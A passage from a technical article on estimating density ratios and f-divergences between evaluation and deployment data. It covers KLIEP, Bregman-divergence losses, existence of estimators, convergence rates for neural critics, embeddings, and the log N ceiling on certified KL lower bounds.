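With one indicator feature for Spanish and another for all other languages, H has 0.1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and h is (0.3, 0.7). With λ = 0, the coefficients equal the correct ratios, 3 and 0.78. The fit is much worse when evaluation inputs follow N(0,1), deployment inputs follow N(1,1), and the features are 1 and x. There H is the identity matrix and h is (1, 1), so g(x) = 1 + x, while the true ratio is exp(x − ½). At x = 3, the estimate is 4 instead of 12.2. The estimate is negative below x = −1, where 16% of the evaluation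 inputs lie.

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) rules out negative ratios. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes the version with g(x) = α·φ(x), in which the features and the coefficients α are all non-negative:

maximise mean_Q[log g], subject to mean_P[g] = 1

This is the objective of Nguyen and colleagues, with the term −mean_P[g] turned into a constraint that the average ratio be exactly 1. Another version models the ratio as exp(Δ·t(x)) divided by its average over the evaluation sample, where t(x) is a list of features and Δ their coefficients. The loss to minimise is then

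−Δ·mean_Q[t] + log mean_P[exp(Δ·t)]

which is the Donsker-Varadhan formula with a linear critic and the sign reversed. For the two normal distributions with t(x) = x, the expected loss has its minimum at Δ = 1, which gives the true ratio.

Kernel mean matching instead weights each evaluation point so that the weighted average of the features matches their average in the deployment data. Hines and Miles object that several methods of this type return weights only for the observed points. These methods therefore give no ratio for a new input, and one cannot use cross-validation to choose their settings.

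### Why the losses agree

All three losses (classification, least squares and KL) measure a distance from g to the true ratio. Take a strictly convex function h and draw its tangent at g. The vertical gap between the curve and that tangent at r is a Bregman divergence:

h(r) − h(g) − h'(g)(r − g)

The gap is zero when g = r and positive otherwise. Averaging it under P, replacing the average of r × h'(g) under P with the average of h'(g) under Q, and dropping the constant E_P[h(r)] leaves

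E_P[g h'(g) − h(g)] − E_Q[h'(g)]

Both averages have sample versions, so any strictly convex h gives a usable loss.

| Method | h(t) | Loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ½(t − 1)² | ½ mean_P[g²] − mean_Q[g] |
| KL | t log t − t | mean_P[g] − mean_Q[log g] |
| Logistic classification | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | −mean_P[log(1 − s)] − mean_Q[log s], where s = g/(1 + g) |

The last loss is the usual cross-entropy with equal weight on the two samples. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) list the same three cases. Both print log t instead of t log t in the logistic row, which must be a slip because the resulting function is concave. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) extends the least-squares case to more than two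 distributions. Hines and Miles note that fitting a classifier is equivalent to minimising a Bregman divergence for a broad class of losses, not only cross-entropy. For example, *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses a loss based on Hellinger distance to fit log r with boosted decision trees.

With unlimited data and a model class that contains r, every row of the table leads to the same answer. Otherwise the choice of h matters, because it determines how heavily errors are penalized at different values of r. For a small error, the Bregman divergence is about ½h''(r)(g − r)², and h''(r) is 1 for least squares, 1/r for KL and 1/(r(1 + r)) for logistic classification. Least squares therefore penalizes a 10% error 100 times as much where r = 10 as where r = 1. The factor is 10 for KL and less than 2 for logistic classification. Inputs with a large r are rare in the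 evaluation sample, so a least-squares fit can depend heavily on a few test questions. A classifier is less sensitive to them, but its loss also penalizes errors in the largest ratios only lightly.

### When the loss has no minimum

For some pairs of samples, no fitted ratio exists. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (Banzato, Drton and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss for the exponential version of KLIEP has a minimum exactly when the mean feature vector of the deployment sample lies inside the convex hull of the evaluation points. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains the feature vectors of all the evaluation inputs. If the mean lies outside it, some linear combination of the features is larger at the deployment mean than at every evaluation point. Increasing Δ in that direction then keeps lowering the loss, so there is no minimum.

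Their example has a single feature, with the values −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the evaluation sample.

- If the deployment mean is 1, the loss has a minimum, at Δ of about 0.42.
- If the deployment mean is 2, on the edge of the region, the loss falls towards −log 4 as Δ grows but never reaches it.
- If the deployment mean is 3, the loss is roughly −Δ − log 4 for large Δ, so it falls without limit and the estimated KL divergence is infinite.

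A single word can cause this. Suppose the features record which words each question contains, and one of 1,000 logged questions names a courier that no test question mentions. The feature for that name has a mean of 0.001 in the log and is 0 for every test question. Each increase of 1 in its coefficient lowers the loss by 0.001, however large the coefficient already is, so the loss has no minimum. Banzato and colleagues warn that with many features, the deployment mean will lie outside the region with high probability.

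A penalty of λ times the size of Δ restores the minimum if λ is larger than the distance from the deployment mean to the region. If the penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, this distance is the largest gap in any one feature. Banzato and colleagues found that a value of λ recommended in earlier work was often too small. They simulated pairs of normal distributions with 144 to 400 variables, 100 times for each setting, and changed how some of the variables depend on each other. For networks with randomly placed links, the loss lacked a minimum in up to 90% of simulations even when only 10 links had changed. Enlarging the sample that stood in for the deployment data did not help while the other sample stayed at 1,000 points. Adding a penalty on the squared size of Δ, however small, guarantees a minimum.

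Least squares with λ above zero always has a solution because its loss is quadratic. Unpenalised logistic regression can have no solution, but only when a linear boundary puts all the deployment points on one side and all the evaluation points on the other (points of either kind may lie on the boundary). The courier's name also meets this condition. In all such cases, adding a penalty makes the ratio finite, but its size at the new inputs then depends on the penalty as well as the data.

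### Estimators without a fitted critic

Some methods avoid choosing and training a critic. The simplest uses distances to nearest neighbours. If the nearest of n points lies at distance a in d dimensions, the density there is roughly proportional to 1/(n × a^d). For a logged question at distance a from the nearest other logged question and distance b from the nearest test question, this gives

r ≈ (n_P/n_Q) × (b/a)^d

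Averaging log r over the logged questions estimates the KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues mention an estimator of this type that had beaten earlier methods in experiments but had no proven convergence rate at the time. The exponent d makes the method very sensitive to small differences in distance. In 100 dimensions, a test question only 10% further away than the nearest logged one implies a ratio of nearly 14,000. The method also still divides one density estimate by another. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) groups it with other methods that do this and proposes fitting a local polynomial to the ratio instead.

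*Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026) uses only the order of the points. In one dimension, the method draws K evaluation points from P and one deployment point from Q, then counts how many of the K are at or below the deployment point. If P and Q are the same, each count from 0 to K is equally likely. The f-divergence between the actual distribution of counts and a uniform one is a lower bound on D_f(Q||P), and this bound never decreases as K increases.

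With K = 1, the method uses only which of two points is larger. If the evaluation data follow N(0,1) and the deployment data follow N(1,1), the deployment point is larger 76% of the time. The KL divergence of (0.24, 0.76) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.14 nats, while the true divergence between the two normals is 0.5. Stein and de Frutos tested the same pair with 10,000 points from each distribution, and their estimate averaged 88% of the true value at K = 32 and 98% at K = 512. When the means differed by 2, it averaged 78% and 96%. A larger K also makes the estimate noisier. In one of their tests with K = 512, the estimate averaged 107% of the true value, which can happen because it is guaranteed to be a lower bound only when computed from the true distributions.

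For data with many dimensions, Stein and de Frutos project both samples onto random lines and average the results. The average is still a lower bound but can be a very weak one. When two normal distributions with identity covariance differ only in their means, averaging over all directions divides the KL divergence by d, so a shift of 0.5 nats in 768 dimensions becomes 0.0007 nats. They multiply by d to correct for this, which worked fairly well in their tests with shifted means, but the corrected number can be too high for other distributions. They acknowledge that one-dimensional projections can miss a change in how variables depend on each other. They also report steadier estimates than a neural estimator's in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. But the coordinates in that test were independent, and their method used this by adding up one rank estimate for each coordinate, while the neural estimator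 did not have that advantage.

Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, keeps the features but removes the iterative training. The KL divergence equals an integral of weighted chi-squared divergences, each of which is a least-squares problem with a known solution. Bach shows that the whole integral needs only a few averages. Let μ_P and μ_Q be the mean feature vectors and Σ_P and Σ_Q the averages of φφᵀ under the two distributions. Find vectors v_i and numbers λ_i (generalised eigenvalues) such that Σ_Q v_i = λ_i Σ_P v_i, scaled so that v_iᵀΣ_P v_i = 1. The estimate is then

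sum over i of c(λ_i) × ((μ_Q − μ_P)·v_i)², where c(λ) = (λ log λ − λ + 1)/(λ − 1)²

With indicator features for Spanish and other languages, the λ_i are the two likelihood ratios, 3 and 0.78. The corresponding terms in the formula are 0.130 and 0.024, which add up to the true divergence of 0.15 nats. In general, the formula gives a lower bound on the divergence, and adding features tightens it. The same calculation also estimates log r as a quadratic function of the features. The implied ratio is the exponential of this estimate, so it is never negative.

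In a two-dimensional test with 512 random features, Bach's estimator outperformed the least-squares ratio, the usual variational method and kernel density estimation. Fixed features did not work well enough as the dimension rose to 128, so Bach used a neural network to learn them, and the estimator again outperformed the variational method. Learning the features requires iterative training, which fixed features avoid, and Bach has no proof that this training converges. All the data were synthetic, and in the high-dimensional test the true ratio depended on only one of the original variables.

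### Using the ratio to locate a shift

The most direct way to find out what is new in deployment is to sort the logged inputs by the fitted ratio r and read the ones at the top. To keep memorised messages off the list, the company could fit the ratio on half of each sample, score the other half and read the 50 logged questions with the largest r. It should put all of a customer's messages in the same half, or near-copies will appear in both. The test questions with the smallest r show what customers have stopped asking about.

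Suppose 35 of those 50 questions are about a new courier. This suggests that courier questions are part of the shift, which the company can check by counting them in fresh samples of test and logged questions. If it finds 60 in 1,000 logged questions and 5 in 1,000 test questions, the ratio for the group is about 12, and no model is needed to estimate it. If it still finds 60 logged questions but none in the test sample, the counts set no upper limit on the ratio, but they do set a lower one. With 95% confidence, courier questions make up less than 0.3% of the evaluation distribution, so r is probably at least 20. A classifier's estimate of 500 would mostly reflect its penalty and calibration.

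A group's importance depends on its size as well as its ratio. One strange message may have a ratio of 1,000 but make up a ten-thousandth of the traffic, while a topic with a ratio of 1.5 makes up half of it. Dividing the KL divergence among groups takes both into account. A group with probability p in the evaluation data and ratio r contributes p × (r log r − r + 1), which is never negative. If r is constant within each group, the contributions add up to the whole divergence. In the Spanish example, Spanish questions contribute 0.13 of the 0.15 nats, or 84%.

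## How the choice of function class decides accuracy

Every estimator described so far searches a limited set of functions, such as weighted sums of a few features, kernel functions or neural networks of a given size. The estimator misses part of the divergence if this set is too small, and fits chance differences between the two samples if it is too large.

### Where the error comes from

Write F for the function class, J(T) for the variational objective E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)], and J_n(T) for the same objective with averages over n points from each distribution. The estimate is the largest value of J_n over F. Nguyen and colleagues show that its distance from the true divergence is at most the sum of two terms:

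- the approximation error, which is D_f(Q||P) minus the largest value of J over F
- the estimation error, which is the largest gap between J_n(T) and J(T) for any T in F

The bound holds because the maxima of J_n and J over F cannot differ by more than the largest gap between J_n and J at any single function in F. Adding functions to F gives the search more candidates, which can only lower the approximation error, but the sample averages may be wrong for the added functions too, so the estimation error can only rise.

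A case with no shift shows roughly how large the estimation error is. Suppose that P = Q and that the critic is a weighted sum of k uncorrelated features, fitted with the Donsker-Varadhan formula. If each feature has variance 1, the fitted value is about half the squared distance between the two samples' mean feature vectors, which averages k/n when k is much smaller than n. With 1,000 questions on each side, 20 features produce a spurious divergence of about 0.02 nats, and 100 features produce about 0.1, not far from the 0.15 nats in the Spanish example. On fresh data, a fitted critic with 20 features gives an estimate of about −0.02 nats. With 768 features, the deployment mean almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the 1,000 evaluation points, so the unpenalised estimate is infinite even though there is no shift.

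Both terms assume that training finds the best function in F. When it doesn't, the shortfall is an optimisation error. Sreekumar, Zhang and Goldfeld (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Performance Guarantees for Neural Estimation of f-Divergences*, describe a fundamental trade-off between approximation and estimation but leave optimisation error to future work. Theorems about neural critics usually leave it out too, proving that good weights exist without showing that gradient descent will reach them.

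Foss and Lamperski (2025), in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, include the training in their bound by simplifying the network. They draw the weights of its single hidden layer at random and never change them, so the critic is linear in the m output coefficients that remain. The Donsker-Varadhan objective is then concave in those coefficients and has no false maxima. Each training step uses one new point from each distribution, and a running average estimates the troublesome denominator in the gradient. After T steps, with high probability, the error is of order

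m^(−1/2) + T^(−1/3)

Halving the second term takes eight times as many points. The theorem requires both distributions to lie inside a ball of radius R and the log ratio to be smooth enough to have more derivatives than the data have dimensions. If R and the constant that limits the output coefficients are both 1, the factor in front of T^(−1/3) is about 43,000, so the bound would fall below 0.1 nats only after some 10^17 steps. Foss and Lamperski tested the algorithm in two and five dimensions on a truncated normal against a uniform distribution, and found it generally less accurate than an estimator from the scikit-learn library. The theorem shows that a guarantee covering training is possible, but it can't be used to choose a sample size.

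### Classes that miss a shift

In the earlier example of P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0,4), a linear critic detects nothing, while one that includes x² recovers all 0.81 nats. The approximation error shrinks across the classes in between. In the table, each critic is the best weighted sum of the listed features plus a constant.

| Features | Best value (nats) | Share of the true KL |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0% |
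| x, abs(x) | 0.65 | 80% |
| x, abs(x), excess of abs(x) over 2 | 0.78 | 97% |
| x, x² | 0.81 | 100% |

A small neural network can produce the features in the second and third rows, because a standard neuron computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a bend and sloped on the other. Two neurons that bend at 0 make abs(x), and two more that bend at −2 and 2 make the excess.

The last row has no approximation error but is harder to estimate. When fixed in advance, the critic built on abs(x) has a standard error of about 0.08 nats with 1,000 fresh points from each distribution. With the ideal critic, the estimate includes the average of r over the evaluation sample. The variance of r under P is infinite here, so the error shrinks only at about n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many points instead of four times as many.

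A class can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose the test questions are either short or long and either about refunds or about deliveries, with all four combinations equally common. In deployment, half the questions are short and about refunds, and the other half are long and about deliveries. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A critic that adds a score for length to a score for topic recovers none of it, because half the questions are still short and half are still about refunds.

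Decision trees can recover the shift if each tree splits on both length and topic, but sums of single-split trees cannot. Training the larger trees may still fail, because the usual algorithm picks the split that gives the largest immediate improvement, and in this example neither split helps until the other is in place. That would be an optimisation error, because the class contains the ideal critic.

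Another way to build a class is projection pursuit, which adds up functions of one variable, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights learned from the data. If the features "short" and "refund" each count as 1 when present, their sum is always 0 or 2 in deployment but equals 1 for half the test questions. A function of this sum alone recovers the full 0.69 nats. A network with one hidden layer has the same form, with a neuron in place of each function of one variable.

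### Metric entropy

The estimation error depends on how many different functions a class contains. Most classes are infinite, so statisticians count the functions needed to come within distance δ of every member. The logarithm of that number is the metric entropy of the class at scale δ.

The logarithm appears because the largest chance error grows slowly with the number of functions. For one function with standard deviation 1, the average over n = 1,000 points is typically wrong by about 0.03. The largest error among N such functions is about √(2 log N/n), which is 0.17 for a million functions and 0.68 for 10^100. Neural networks and kernel classes contain far more functions than that at fine scales, so their entropy matters even with large samples.

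For functions of d variables whose first a derivatives are bounded, the entropy grows like δ^(−d/a) as δ shrinks. In ten dimensions, halving δ doubles the entropy if a is 10 and multiplies it by 32 if a is 2. The sum of the chance errors over finer and finer scales is finite only if d/a is below 2. This is equivalent to a > d/2, a condition that appears throughout the theory.

### How fast the error shrinks when the ratio is smooth

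When a exceeds d/2, Nguyen and colleagues obtain two rates. The error in the likelihood ratio, measured as the square root of ½E_P[(√r − √g)²], is of order

n^(−a/(d+2a))

and the error in the KL divergence is of order n^(−1/2). No estimator can improve on either rate for every pair of distributions that satisfies the conditions.

The divergence is easier to estimate than the ratio because a small error in the critic has only a second-order effect on the objective. The critic's contribution to the error therefore shrinks at the square of the ratio's rate, n^(−2a/(d+2a)). The remaining error is the ordinary sampling error of two averages, which shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2). The critic's contribution shrinks faster than this exactly when a exceeds d/2. A company can therefore have a good estimate of the total shift but a much poorer one of which questions have become more common.

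The theorem also requires the data to lie in a bounded region and F to contain the true ratio, so the approximation error is zero by assumption. The functions in F must all be bounded above, and for the KL rate they must also all stay above some positive constant. In the penalised version, λ must shrink no faster than n^(−2a/(d+2a)). Nguyen and colleagues used a penalty proportional to 1/n in their simulations and acknowledged that this might not be the best rate.

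These conditions are hard to meet for text. A company that represents each question by d = 768 numbers would need the ratio to have more than 384 derivatives, and no one can check this from samples. Nguyen and colleagues left open how their estimator behaves when the ratio has fewer than d/2 derivatives.

### What is known for neural networks

A finite network rarely contains the true log ratio, so a bound for neural critics has to include the approximation error. For KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger, Sreekumar and Goldfeld prove that a network with one hidden layer of k neurons has an error of order

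k^(−1/2) + n^(−1/2)

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. With as many neurons as points in each sample, the total error is of order n^(−1/2), the best possible rate. The earlier paper by Sreekumar and colleagues had reached only n^(−1/4). The KL result also covers the Donsker-Varadhan formula, and therefore MINE, though with different constants.

A Fourier transform writes the ideal critic as a sum of waves. The bound requires that the sizes of these waves, each multiplied by the square of its frequency, add up to less than some limit M. A critic that meets this condition is, in effect, an average over infinitely many neurons. Averaging k of them chosen at random gives an error of order k^(−1/2), just as polling k people does regardless of the size of the population.

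Dimension still affects the bound, although it does not appear in the exponent. Sreekumar and Goldfeld show that the condition holds if the log ratio has about d/2 + 3 derivatives, slightly more than Nguyen and colleagues assume. For KL, the two terms also include factors of d^(1/2) and d^(3/2), and the second factor is 1,000 in 100 dimensions. If the user doesn't know M, the limits on the weights have to grow with the network, and the second term gains a factor of (log k)^7, which is about 750,000 for 1,000 neurons. If the log ratio is merely continuous, Sreekumar and Goldfeld still prove that the KL estimate converges, but only for networks with at most about ¼ log n neurons, or three neurons for a million points.

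Total variation does worse because its ideal critic jumps from −½ to ½ where r crosses 1. A jump has so much high-frequency content that its spectral total is infinite. Sreekumar and Goldfeld replace the jump with a smooth slope that gets steeper as the network grows. With k = n, the error is of order n^(−s/(2(s+d+2))), where s is at most 1 and measures how regular the boundary is between the regions where r is below and above 1.

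The next table shows how many times larger the sample must be to halve each bound, ignoring constants. The KL and ratio columns use the rates of Nguyen and colleagues with d/2 + 1 derivatives, and the total variation column uses s = 1.

| Dimensions | KL | Ratio | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 4 | 13 | 67 million |
| 100 | 4 | 16 | 10^62 |

The total variation figures come from an upper bound, so a different method or analysis might improve on them. They also concern the full total variation, whereas the accuracy of one fixed classifier gives a lower bound on it. That lower bound can be estimated with error of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension.

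### Unbounded ratios and local fits

Boundedness fails even in simple cases such as the running example of N(0,1) against N(m,1), where r has no upper limit. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, relax the condition for deep networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss. They cap the network's output at a level that grows slightly faster than log n, where n is the sample size, so that the network can fit a growing ratio without overfitting to a few extreme points. The average squared error is of order n^(−2a/(d+2a)) times a power of log n. Ignoring the logarithms, this is the square of the ratio rate above.

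They require the probability under P that r exceeds t to fall at least exponentially in t, rather than requiring an upper limit on r. In one of their examples, r equals x, where x follows an exponential distribution under P. But Xu and colleagues point out that a shift in the mean of a normal distribution violates the condition, because r then has a heavier, log-normal tail. The logistic loss also requires 1/r to have a similarly light tail and the deployment distribution to cover everything the evaluation distribution does. The logarithmic factors are also large. Even for least squares, log n is raised to a power above 8, and its eighth power is already about 5 million with 1,000 points.

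*Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) fits a separate polynomial around each point x. It uses the same least-squares loss as uLSIF, but weights each sample point by its closeness to x. The error at x is of order n^(−a/(d+2a)), with no logarithmic factor, even at the edge of the data. The method needs a smooth ratio but not smooth densities. The paper proves that the same conditions allow densities too irregular for any method to estimate consistently, which is a strong argument for estimating the ratio directly.

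The method still needs enough evaluation points near x, and in high dimension the neighbourhood must be so wide that its points are no longer close to x. Its radius is proportional to n^(−1/(2a+d)). With 1,000 points and one derivative, this factor is 0.18 in two dimensions and 0.99 in 768. The smaller sample also limits the rate. If a company has 1,000 test questions, logging a million customer questions instead of 1,000 will not remove the error from the test questions. For neural critics, Sreekumar and Goldfeld replace n^(−1/2) with √(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) when the samples differ in size, so the extra logs would reduce the estimation error by less than 30%.

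The paper also estimates KL and other averages of a smooth function of the ratio. It fits the ratio on a small part of the data, corrects the divergence for the first-order effect of errors in the fit, and averages over the rest. If the number of derivatives a exceeds d/2 and r lies between two known positive constants, the result is approximately normal in large samples, so the user can attach a confidence interval to the divergence. For KL(Q||P) with equal samples, the variance approaches (Var_Q[log r] + Var_P[r])/n, the same as if the ideal critic r were known, so estimating the ratio adds no variance in the limit. With fewer than d/2 derivatives, the KL error is of order n^(−2a/(d+2a)). For two derivatives in 100 dimensions, halving that error takes 67 million times as much data.

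### A restricted class defines its own divergence

All these rates treat the true f-divergence as the target. One can instead take the class as given and define a new quantity:

D_F(Q||P) = sup over T in F of {E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)]}

If the target is D_F, the best value that F can reach, there is no approximation error. For networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, Sreekumar and Goldfeld show that the estimation error is of order n^(−1/2) without any smoothness condition on the density ratio. However, D_F is a weaker measure than D_f and can be zero even when P and Q differ.

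For a critic that is linear in some features, the Donsker-Varadhan value is exactly the smallest KL divergence from P of any distribution whose mean features equal those of Q. In the variance example, the mean of abs(x) doubles from 0.80 to 1.60, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.65 nats, the value in the table. If the features are message length and a complaint score, the value is the minimum change in the distribution of questions that could account for the new averages. A small function class is therefore enough for someone who cares only about those averages.

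Dropping the conjugate gives an integral probability metric:

sup over T in F of {E_Q[T] − E_P[T]}

An integral probability metric is the largest absolute difference between a function's average on the evaluation data and its average on the deployment data, over all functions T, called critics, in a class F, provided that F contains −T whenever it contains T. F must be limited in some way, because otherwise multiplying a critic by 10 would multiply the result by 10.

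The limit on T determines the metric. If T may take any values from −½ to ½, the result is total variation. If T may change by at most 1 for each unit of distance, the result is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. A class of kernel functions with bounded complexity gives maximum mean discrepancy, the basis of a widely used two-sample test.

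The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart inputs are, which f-divergences ignore. Between N(0,1) and N(m,1), it is |m|. Between N(0,1) and N(0,4), it is 0.80, and |x| is an ideal critic. If some deployment inputs fall just outside the support of P, KL is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance remains small if few inputs have moved or if they haven't moved far. Multiplying every embedding by 10 also multiplies the distance by 10, so a Wasserstein distance between embeddings is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the distance between two random halves of the test questions.

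### The embedding is part of the class

Most critics can only take numbers as input, so an embedding e(x) turns each question x into a vector, and the critic then computes T(e(x)). Not every function of x can be written in this form, so choosing an embedding restricts the function class even if T can be any function.

The lower bound of Nguyen and colleagues holds for any class, so it applies to critics of the form T(e(x)). The averages of T(e(x)) over questions equal the averages of T over embeddings, and the best value over all T is the f-divergence between the two distributions of embeddings. Writing P_e and Q_e for these distributions gives

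D_f(Q_e||P_e) ≤ D_f(Q||P)

By the data-processing inequality, processing the inputs cannot increase an f-divergence between the evaluation and deployment data. This also applies to summaries, topic labels and a system's answers, if the same unchanged system produced them for both datasets.

Suppose an embedding gives Spanish and Portuguese questions the same vectors. In the test data, 10% of questions are in Spanish, 10% in Portuguese and 80% in other languages. In deployment, the shares are 2%, 30% and 68%. The KL divergence of the deployment shares from the test shares is 0.19 nats. The embedding merges Spanish and Portuguese into one group, whose share grows from 20% to 32%, so the divergence computed on the embeddings is 0.04 nats. The group's ratio of deployment share to test share is 1.6, the average of 0.2 for Spanish and 3 for Portuguese. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the ratios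 before applying the convex function f that defines the divergence can lower the result but cannot raise it.

An embedding preserves the KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger divergences exactly when r is the same for all inputs it maps to the same point. It can therefore discard much of the input without lowering the divergence, provided the discarded information does not help tell whether a question came from the test or the logs. This reduces the number of dimensions and therefore the estimation error. But if the embedding merges the inputs that distinguish P from Q, neither a larger network nor more data can separate them again.

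Processing the data can increase some integral probability metrics. For example, multiplying all the data by 10 increases the Wasserstein distance between two different distributions. Even where the data-processing inequality holds, it applies to the true distributions, so an estimate based on a short embedding can exceed one based on the full text if the critic for the full text was poorly trained.

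### Choosing a class in practice

One can't use the theory to choose the function class, because its conditions depend on the unknown density ratio. The held-out objective is a better guide. With the first variational formula and a fixed f, every critic's average score on fresh data is at most the true divergence, so a higher average means a tighter bound. One can therefore use held-out scores to compare a linear critic, boosted trees and several networks, on several embeddings. This doesn't work for integral probability metrics, where a larger class can score higher merely because it allows steeper functions.

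The company would divide each sample into three parts, keeping all of a customer's messages in the same part. It would fit every candidate critic on the first part, pick the one with the highest objective on the second, and report that critic's objective on the third. The third part is necessary because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten equally good critics have scores with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05 nats, the highest score will exceed their shared expected score by about 0.08 nats on average.

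Comparing training and held-out scores helps to find the cause of a low value:

- If the training score is far above the held-out score, estimation error is large, and a smaller class, a stronger penalty or more data should help.
- If a larger class that contains a smaller one has a lower unpenalised training score, the optimiser has failed, since the larger class includes the smaller one's best critic.
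- If both scores are near zero, the class may have missed the shift.

Planting a shift of known size can help with the last case. The company can plant one by splitting its test questions at random into two halves, leaving the first alone, and keeping each question in the second with a probability proportional to a chosen weight. To raise the share of Spanish from 10% to 30%, it keeps every Spanish question and 26% of the rest, which reproduces the Spanish example with its true divergence of 0.15 nats. Only a third of the questions in the second half remain, so a strong planted shift needs a large bank of questions.

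Thinning has an advantage over mixing in new material because it always keeps the questions inside the support of P. New material, such as questions in a language that the test never contained, may fall outside that support, and then there is no finite KL to check the estimate against.

The planted shifts should include changes that a simple class would miss. In the example of length and topic, keeping all short refund and long delivery questions but only a third of the other two combinations plants a shift of 0.13 nats without changing the overall share of short questions or refund questions. Suppose a linear critic recovers 0.13 of the 0.15 nats for the language shift but none of the 0.13 nats for this shift, while boosted trees recover 0.11 and 0.09. The trees would be the safer choice, even though they recover slightly less of the language shift. The company should also run the whole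 procedure on two unthinned halves, where the reported value should be near or slightly below zero. All of these runs should use as many questions as the real comparison, because a class that works with 10,000 questions may overfit 1,000.

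## Why large shifts are hard to measure

Suppose all the company's customers now write in Portuguese, and their questions have the same distribution as the Portuguese part of the evaluation distribution. If a share a of the evaluation distribution is in Portuguese, r is 1/a on every Portuguese question and KL(Q||P) is log(1/a). Suppose also that none of the 1,000 test questions is in Portuguese. The share could be one in a thousand (a divergence of 6.9 nats), one in a million (13.8 nats) or one in a billion (20.7 nats), and the test questions would look the same.

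The samples do give a lower bound on the divergence. As with the courier questions, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the KL divergence is at least 5.8 nats. How far the true value exceeds this bound depends on questions that are not in the test sample.

### A ceiling of log N

No method can raise that floor much. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved this for any procedure that turns samples into a lower bound, B, on KL(Q||P). Their premises are:

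- B uses N independent samples from P. It may also use complete knowledge of Q, which is more than any deployment log provides.
- B is at or below the true KL with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ might be 1%.
- That guarantee holds for every pair of distributions P and Q.

The conclusion is that, for any P and any N of at least 2, B is at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. (They write this as ln N, and swap the letters P and Q.)

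The proof hides a little of Q inside P. Define a mixture

P' = (1 − 1/N)P + (1/N)Q

The density of P' is at least q/N everywhere, so the ratio of q to that density never exceeds N, and KL(Q||P') is at most log N. The guarantee also holds for P', so on samples from P' the bound B exceeds log N with probability at most δ.

Now draw each of N samples from P' by tossing a coin that selects Q with probability 1/N and P otherwise. All N tosses select P with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and close to 37% when N is large. In that case, the samples have the same distribution as N samples from P. So if B exceeds log N with probability ε on samples from P, it does so with probability at least ε/4 on samples from P'. That probability is at most δ, so ε is at most 4δ.

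The ceiling is 6.9 nats with 1,000 test questions and 13.8 with a million. Certifying a divergence of 80 nats would take about 5 × 10^34 test questions. Logging more customer questions does not raise the ceiling, because N counts only the samples from P. The size of the deployment sample sets the ceiling for the opposite direction, KL(P||Q).

The log N ceiling no longer applies if one makes assumptions about the distributions or gives up the guarantee. Suppose both distributions are known to be normal with variance 1, and their means differ by 20, so the KL is 200 nats. With 1,000 points from each, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of 0.045, which is small enough to certify about 198 nats at 99% confidence. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality, since the evaluation sample contains no points near the deployment mean. An estimate without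 a guarantee can also exceed log N. McAllester and Stratos propose one for mutual information, the difference between two estimated entropies, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

### What goes wrong in the average

Both variational formulas for KL contain an average over P. When the critic is ideal, this is the average of r, and its true value is 1. An estimate of this average from n evaluation points has variance Var_P[r]/n, which is the chi-squared divergence divided by n.

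Chi-squared grows at least exponentially with KL. The average of r² under P equals the average of r under Q, and Jensen's inequality gives

1 + chi-squared = E_Q[r] = E_Q[exp(log r)] ≥ exp(E_Q[log r]) = exp(KL)

Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the variance of the density ratio's sample mean is at least (exp(KL) − 1)/n. A better critic cannot get below this bound, because the bound already assumes a perfect one. In the running example of N(0,1) against N(m,1), the true chi-squared divergence, which is n times the variance, is far above the bound's exp(KL) − 1.

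| Shift m | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Standard error of the average of r, n = 1,000 | Points needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.04 | 172 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.23 | 5,360 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,102 | 2.8 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.9 million | 94 | 889 million |

At m = 4, the average of r has a standard error of 94, but in most samples it falls much closer than that to its true value of 1, because r is large only at values of x that P hardly ever produces. In half of all samples of 1,000, no point exceeds 3.2, and the average of r in those samples is about 0.21. The ideal critic then gives about 8.8 nats with the first KL formula and about 9.6 with Donsker-Varadhan, when the true value is 8. About 3% of samples contain a point above 4, and each such point adds at least 3 to the average. A single point at 5 adds 163 and makes the first formula's estimate roughly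 −150, but only about one sample in 3,500 contains a point that large.

A fixed critic's held-out score is correct on average for the first formula, but it can still be too high in most samples if it is far too low in a few. The spread among a few reruns would not reveal the problem, because most of the variance comes from points that none of the runs would contain. An estimate of 8.8 nats from 1,000 points is consistent with the theorem. If the samples had come from P' instead, they would have looked the same more than a third of the time, but the true divergence would have been at most 6.9 nats.

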